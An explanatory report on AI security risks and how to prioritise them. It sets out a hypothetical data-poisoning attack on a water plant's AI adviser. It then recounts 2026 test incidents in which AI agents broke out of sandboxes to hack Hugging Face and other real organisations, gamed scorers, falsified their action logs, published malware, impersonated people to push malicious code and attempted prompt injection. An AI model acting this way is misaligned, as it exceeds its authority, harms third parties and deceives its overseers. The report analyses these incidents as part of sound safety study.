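In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a water plant adds sodium hydroxide to make its water less acidic, so that the water doesn't corrode the pipes. The usual dose is 20 milligrams per litre. An AI adviser reads sensor data, laboratory notes and suppliers' bulletins, then recommends a dose to the operator. An attacker sends a false bulletin claiming that the chemical is now a tenth as strong, and the adviser recommends 200 milligrams per litre.

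A tenfold increase should make the operator suspicious, but the adviser explains it and cites the bulletin. The plant's own screens may not be a reliable check. Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure* that intruders in 2026 were able to alter the data shown on such displays. The operator could instead phone the supplier or test the chemical directly. CISA similarly recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

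If the operator accepts the recommendation, the controller rejects it because it exceeds a fixed maximum of 40. Conventional code makes this comparison, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. The pump's capacity also limits the dose to 50 milligrams per litre at normal water flow, but that limit rises to 100 at half the flow.

A more careful attacker would aim for a recommendation of 38, which the controller would allow and the operator would be more likely to accept. The only remaining safeguard would be the plant's independent safety system, in which a separate sensor measures the treated water and a relay stops the pump if the water becomes too alkaline.

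| Barrier | Would it stop a dose of 200? | Would it stop a dose of 38? | Does it depend on the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probably | Perhaps not | Partly: the AI supplies the advice and the reasons |
| Controller's maximum of 40 | Yes | No | No, if the AI cannot change it |
| Pump's capacity | It would reduce the dose to 50 at normal flow | No | No |
| Separate sensor and relay | Yes | Yes, if the water becomes too alkaline | No |

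A barrier can be independent of the AI model but still rely on the same data, as the conventional check did in Xia's experiment. The separate sensor helps because it takes its own measurement and has its own connection to the pump. Someone still has to calibrate the sensor, and it should be impossible to reprogram the sensor or the controller from the AI system's network.

These limits protect only against an overdose. The plant would also need a minimum dose and an alarm for low disinfectant levels in case an attacker got the adviser to recommend too little.

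Contractor describes a similar overdose attempt at Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021. The sodium hydroxide setting rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million before an operator reversed it. Later accounts have disputed whether an outsider was responsible, and there is no sign that AI played a part.

### Has anyone caused an outage this way?

None of the official guidance or incident reports discussed here confirms an outage or injury caused by exploiting an AI component inside a utility. The known attacks on water systems used much simpler weaknesses.

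In July and August 2026, attackers interfered with water systems in at least a dozen US states. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that they reached industrial controllers exposed to the internet, some without passwords, and locked out the operators. The FBI said utilities had lost water pressure and suffered flooding. In Clayton County, Georgia, the water authority, which serves 300,000 customers, told people to boil their water after pressure dropped. Service returned within hours. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. The reports do not identify an AI component as the way the attackers got in.

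Attackers have also used AI against utilities, which is a different problem from vulnerabilities in the utilities' own AI systems. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to the security company Dragos, the attackers used Claude and GPT models to write tools and explore the utility's office network. Claude identified a system connected to the plant as a promising target, but the attackers failed to get into the plant's systems.

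The public record is probably incomplete. Michael Garcia, the OT Cyber Coalition's policy director, told CBS News that no federal regulation requires local utilities to report hacks. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) cites the coalition's figure of hundreds of affected water systems, many more than appear in the local reports that CBS News lists.

An attack through an AI adviser would be especially easy to miss. If the operator at the hypothetical plant had accepted the false dose, the records might show only that an employee entered the wrong number. CISA advises plants to log an AI system's inputs and recommendations, and to record its decisions separately from those of staff and other machines.

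The lack of confirmed cases is also only weak evidence that embedded AI is safe. If language models are still mostly on business networks, as the guidance suggests, attackers have had few chances to use them to cause physical damage.

### When many utilities use the same model

The false chemical bulletin could go to every customer of the same supplier. If 50 plants had AI advisers built on one model, the bulletin might mislead many of those advisers on the same day. A failure at the model's provider could also leave all 50 plants without an adviser at once.

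Using different models should reduce the risk of simultaneous errors. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 attack sessions against four models and found that none defeated all four, while a third defeated at least one. This is close to what independent failures would produce. If each model failed 10% of the time, the share of sessions that defeated at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Attacks would defeat all four in only about one session in 10,000. However, these attacks were not adapted to each model. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too, so a determined attacker could probably overcome some of the protection gained from using different models.

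Utilities need to prepare differently for a provider's failure. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which advises them to plan for a crisis that cuts them off from the internet and outside suppliers. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* explains that utilities should be able to operate safely for "weeks to months while isolated". They also need to check whether restoring a system depends on a supplier's licensing server. An AI adviser that runs only in a provider's cloud would stop working as soon as the plant disconnected.

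Running the model on site would solve that problem, but plants using the same model would still share its weaknesses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the head of one security company also warns that disconnecting does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

The usual fallback is manual control, which helped utilities recover from the attacks of summer 2026, but organisations may not be able to sustain it for long enough. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure reflects respondents' own estimates and does not measure the effect of AI. Relying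 on an AI adviser could make manual operation harder to sustain if operators stop practising the calculations it does for them. A plant could check whether its operators can still work without the adviser by switching it off for a few planned shifts each year.

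## Investigations of AI agents that exceeded their authority

In nearly all the attacks described so far, a person wanted the system to misbehave. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests, although the testers wanted them to attack only practice targets. Because no outsider attacked the agents, these cases are important for comparing ordinary security risks with loss of control. Yet the agents did damage through the same means that criminals had used against LiteLLM: credentials, network access and package repositories.

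### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden "flag", as in a hacking contest. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. According to OpenAI's August technical report, some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

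*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

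The agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The two reports attribute different motives to the agents, based mainly on the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face.

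In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The test encouraged cheating, because some of its tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Still, the agents joined the attack even though their reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. At least 20% of the agents studied also showed an interest in falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all apparently small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

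These findings about motive are less certain than the basic facts of the intrusion. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

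### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had signs of trouble for more than two months before it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tries to break into OpenAI's internal package repository |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym test but let the test continue |
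| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over the package repository and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |

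Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on the missed warnings. Security advisers also criticised OpenAI's monitoring and governance in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). In early July, incident response leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating.

As far as the two reports show, nobody at OpenAI deliberately ended the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

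### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the access.

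Anthropic ran these tests with an outside company, Irregular. The models had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

| Model | What it did | When the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
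| Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious package on PyPI | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist. It published malware under the package's name, much as slopsquatters do. The malware was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security system removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The malware stole that company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

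Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This description is reasonable because the test gave the models false information about their network. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the company was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it happened in one run, after the model had broken in.

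### The UK institute's tests, live and simulated

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which the institute intentionally gave agents internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

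That is nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 for Sol (3%). These percentages are a poor way to compare the models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and posed as them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also attempted indirect prompt injection by planting instructions where other people's AI systems might read them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

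The agents' instructions were partly to blame. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. However, agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

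In September, AISI published results from simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had.

This seems to conflict with Astra's system card, in which OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the less favourable outside tests out of its launch announcement, although the system card does describe them. In some of those tests, Astra asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

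Both sets of results could be correct. Astra may behave better than its predecessors in everyday programming and worse in the situations that AISI simulated.

### Which safeguards were off

The testers had switched off some of the safeguards customers normally get, to measure the models' full hacking ability. Cyber classifiers, which appear in every row of the table, are filters that block dangerous hacking activity.

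| Tests | Safeguards off or absent | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Cyber classifiers, the product's system prompt, and review of risky actions by a second model | Isolation from the internet, which failed |
| Anthropic, April to July | Cyber classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse | The models' safety training |
| AISI, July | Cyber classifiers and, by choice, any block on internet access | Isolation from AISI's other systems, which held |

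These cases therefore cannot show how often the same models exceed their authority in ordinary use. They are better evidence of what happens inside AI companies and testing organizations, where staff run the most capable models with the fewest restrictions.

Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. The Hugging Face case does not fit this suspicion well, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

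### Ordinary security failures, or early loss of control?

These incidents can be read as configuration failures that ordinary security would have prevented. Anthropic's models would not have reached real companies if somebody had checked the network connection. AISI had nobody watching its tests as they ran. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for its package repository, and it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the repository.

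OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. When it tested agents with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven of the 700 attackers, though they would probably have achieved much less, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries.

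Training partly explains why agents carried on after recognising that they were out of bounds, and why Anthropic's newest model stopped when Opus 4.7 didn't. Poor configuration does not explain either. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had increasingly produced agents that probed systems outside their task. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the software instead, and the training process rewarded it for the result. Better network controls might have contained an agent trained like this, but they would not have changed what it had learned. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

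The incidents can also be read as early evidence for loss of control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". Agents ignored limits they had recognised, recruited each other and tampered with records without being told to. This reading would also explain why models from two developers behaved similarly in tests with quite different flaws.

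However, the agents showed little sign of having aims of their own, as AI systems often do in theories of loss of control. They were trying to pass the tests they had been given. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a separate goal and no deliberate attempt to escape. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent concluded in its reasoning that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Wijk's team did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

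The readings are compatible because they mostly explain different things. The agents' training helps to explain why they tried to exceed their authority, and weak security explains how far they got. OpenAI now plans for both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model.

People regained control in every case, so none was a lasting loss of control. AISI needed an hour, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI took longer. Between 8 and 20 July, its agents acted outside human direction without the company understanding what was happening, which was arguably a temporary loss of control. The package repository was shut down on 5 July, but agents were communicating through its replacement within three days. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had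 left behind.

Even then, the agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July, shut down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July, and locked away the models' weights. The loss of control would have lasted only if the agents had kept running somewhere their developer could not reach or had prevented people from shutting them down, and none of the investigations reports either.

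## Arguments and surveys on which AI risks should come first

The Hugging Face intrusion can support a case for either better network security or more work on loss of control, and a government with limited money has to decide how much to spend on each. People were arguing about that choice years before the intrusion. Some think catastrophe should come first, and others think the harm AI is already doing should. A third group thinks ordinary safeguards can deal with both, and a fourth thinks many small failures could add up to a catastrophe.

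### Catastrophe first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

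The best argument for this position is that nobody can learn from an irreversible disaster. Engineers usually make things safer by studying failures, as LiteLLM did when it changed how it published software after the March attack. That method doesn't work for extinction or an irreversible loss of control, so the precautions have to come before the accident that would normally justify them. Bengio and 24 co-authors warned of such a loss in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

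But the same argument works for any disaster somebody can imagine, and a government can't prepare for all of them, so it needs some idea of which are likely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely an AI disaster is. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no precise model to calculate from.

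People who prioritise catastrophic risks can reply that not knowing a probability is no reason to assume it is low. This seems right, and it justifies fairly cheap precautions such as testing models before release. It is a weaker defence of very expensive measures or limits on what people may do, because those are worthwhile only if the danger is reasonably likely.

Many signatories may not hold the position in its strict form. The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but does not rank it above the harms AI causes now. The Center for AI Safety also wrote in its press release that addressing those harms was crucial.

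### Present harm first

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. The paper's listed authors, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

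They argued that the letter ignored harms with identifiable victims, such as artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers who struggled to pay their bills, and people traumatised by filtering what models produce. A regulator can find out what happened to these people and who was responsible. The letter's critics wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic material clearly, and answer for what their systems produce.

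They also objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" makes AI systems sound more capable than they are and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" and that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

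A donor's interests are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false. Talk of doom also may not always help AI companies, since this letter asked them to stop their most important work.

A bigger problem is that always helping documented victims first would leave people unprepared for any new kind of harm. In 2023, it was hypothetical that an AI agent would break into a company without being told to. Three years later it happened to Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she spoke to Reuters.

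The paper's argument that the harms of AI follow from what people and companies do with it is a good answer to this example. Investigations into the intrusion found many human decisions to blame, such as OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in early July. A rule that held developers responsible for their systems would cover that case, whatever one thinks of digital minds. But it would mostly apply after the damage was done, so it would not help if the damage were irreversible.

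### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They think people will mostly stay in control of it, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disastrous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They think it is like the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, an analyst who gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade can't settle the question by measuring anything.

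Their policy, resilience, means preparing society to limit harm from whatever happens. Its main advantage is that governments can start before anyone has settled how dangerous AI will become. The essay uses phishing as an example. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so training it to refuse bad requests does little to prevent phishing. Mail filters and secure browsers work regardless of who wrote the message, and the authors expect similar defences to limit the damage from a misaligned system.

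They also point out that giving a model access to more of a user's private data could help it judge the user's intentions, but would violate least privilege and give an attacker more to steal. This conflict matters for the firm's email assistant.

Some measures meant to build resilience could also increase risk. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. Those three include support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, and rules for reporting failures. The fourth includes promoting competition and releasing models openly. They admit these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but would still pursue them cautiously.

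*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the forum LessWrong, presents biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. It is hard to rely on resilience against a pathogen, which could kill a great many people before society adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restricting access to dangerous materials works against terrorists with or without AI. Even if they are right, the restrictions have to be in place before the first attack, which brings their position closer to that of people who prioritize catastrophic risks.

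The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on another part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself in minor roles before anybody trusted it with important ones, and expected bad behaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and OpenAI kept running its tests for weeks after the first signs of trouble. However, the agents got out through faults such as shared credentials, which a policy of resilience is meant to fix.

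### Continuity

The first two positions treat catastrophe and everyday harm as separate problems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this overlooks one way a catastrophe could happen. Many people imagine catastrophe as a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power, which she calls a "decisive" risk. An "accumulative" risk builds up from smaller harms, none of which threatens humanity alone, until together they pass a critical threshold.

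*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that present AI could make other dangers worse. For example, a government might handle a pandemic badly if AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed public trust in its health advice.

Security failures fit this argument well, because severe vulnerabilities are among the threats Kasirzadeh expects to accumulate. Suppose hospitals, banks and water plants all rely on the same few models, and their staff lose the habit of working without them. Each organisation could recover from a failure by borrowing people and equipment from its neighbours, but not if one attack disabled all of them in the same week.

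Nobody knows where the threshold is, so almost any harm can be presented as a step towards catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that accumulating harms are extremely serious but think they are unlikely to be existential. They blame these harms on the ordinary course of capitalism, whereas Kasirzadeh's account depends largely on people such as cyberattackers. In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for these more diffuse risks.

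A defender of continuity can answer that we can see that some work reduces both kinds of risk without finding the threshold. That justifies fixing weaknesses that many organisations share. It doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and the 2022 paper describes itself as only a first step, with the relative likelihoods still to be estimated.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

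The dispute between the first two positions depends partly on whether attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits.

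Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, they were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't drive out people's other worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A person can worry about two risks at once, but money and staff time that a ministry uses on one risk are not available for another. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of public debate might affect officials differently.

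There is much less evidence about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor report that US state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after the extinction statement, and that dozens passed. They do not break the bills down by subject. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, California's governor vetoed that year's bill on frontier AI safety. Concern about catastrophe does not seem to have dominated American lawmaking, though nobody can say which other bills would have passed if legislators had heard less about extinction.

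Companies have been paying more attention to at least one present risk. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported having a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The figures are self-reported, and having a process is little indication of how many people work on it.

Both kinds of safety work may lose more money and staff to research that makes AI more capable than to each other. Bengio's group estimated in 2024 that 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. If that is roughly right, the two camps are arguing over a small share of the field, and both could grow a great deal by drawing resources from capability research. Properly testing whether one kind of safety work crowds out the other would require comparing the budgets and staff of the same funders and regulators before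 and after 2023, which none of these sources does.

### What experts say when asked to rank the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, but does not rank them. It found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

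Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for numerical estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

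They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophe for the five risks it judged most severe.

| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
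| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

In these estimates, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who expected very expensive fraud but no deaths could therefore have given a high probability of catastrophe, so the 21.5% should not be read as the probability that AI kills a million people.

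Adding the risks up would also be a mistake, because they overlap and would probably occur together. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe without new measures. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way.

Security vulnerabilities in AI systems are counted separately from "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people using AI to attack others. They were not among the top five risks, but the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place.

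The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts' views varied much more. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but 20th for severity.

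The panel may also have been unusually worried. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, with between 34 and 163 people rating each risk. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) did.

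In one such study, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For 2030, Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of catastrophe from forecasting tournaments that range from 0.01% to 0.35%, but a catastrophe in those estimates could mean 800 million deaths. The 2022 tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had seen none of the agents that caused trouble in 2026.

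### The 87% figure

In a World Economic Forum survey, 87% of respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased as a cyber risk over the past year, and 77% said the same of fraud and phishing. The survey asked whether each of several risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The Forum reports that 87% named AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but its own chart shows that the survey did not ask respondents to compare how fast the risks were growing.

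The survey ran from August to October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 chief information security officers. The chief executives ranked fraud as their top concern and AI vulnerabilities second. AI vulnerabilities were not among the security officers' top three concerns, which were ransomware, supply-chain disruption and software flaws.

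The security officers may know better which attacks reach their organisations, but they may also be slower to notice a new one. Chief executives who considered their organisations highly resilient ranked AI vulnerabilities first, while those who considered theirs insufficiently resilient ranked them fourth. The World Economic Forum suggests that resilient organisations are more aware of new risks, but a firm that has dealt with its older problems may also have more time to worry about new ones.

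### Why the answers do not fit on one scale

The table sets the three sets of answers side by side.

| Source | Who answered | What the number measures | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 from the top-rated risk | 21.5% |
| World Economic Forum | Business and security leaders | Share who think AI vulnerabilities increased in a year | 87% |
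| 2022 tournament | Specialists and superforecasters | Typical probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% and 0.38% |

The 87% is a share of people, while the other two figures are probabilities. A risk can grow quickly and still be small, for example if a firm had one incident last year and three this year. The two probabilities can't be compared directly either, because they are for different events over different periods. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to cause $100 billion in losses by 2030 and think extinction almost impossible.

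Comparing the risks would require asking the same people about the same period and measuring harm in the same units, as expected-loss calculations attempt to do. This is difficult even within a single survey. Saeri and colleagues put a permanent authoritarian regime in the same category as one million deaths, but acknowledge that it might be closer in severity to 100 million.

### What the British and American institutes now work on

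Governments have had to set priorities without an agreed way to rank AI risks. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

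The institute has continued to work on loss of control since its name changed. It still tests whether agents exceed their authority, and in 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

The US Department of Commerce made a similar change in June 2025, when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre, part of NIST, works with developers through voluntary agreements. It concentrates on what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and checks foreign AI systems for backdoors. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers for advice on securing AI agents.

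Neither change fits the theory that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The British institute dropped bias from its priorities and added fraud and child abuse, and all three already have victims. Ministers seem to have chosen risks by whether they counted as security matters. Under the new priorities, a researcher studying prompt injection would find more support at either institute than one studying a biased hiring program.

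## Models for comparing security work with catastrophic-risk work

For a minister dividing a budget, it is more useful to know how much harm the next million pounds would prevent in each field than which AI risk is largest. There may be nothing worth funding this year to reduce an enormous risk, while a much smaller one may have a cheap fix that nobody has paid for.

Comparisons usually start with expected loss, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year. Marginal risk reduction is how much the expected loss falls when someone spends a little more on prevention.

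That amount depends on how tractable the problem is (whether extra work would remove a good part of it) and how neglected it is (whether few others are working on it). Neglectedness matters because people usually take the easiest and most effective steps first. At the firm with the email assistant, an engineer might spend the first day blocking access to the payroll folder and the hundredth day slightly improving a filter.

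### A worked example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. A funder can afford one of three programmes, which all cost the same:

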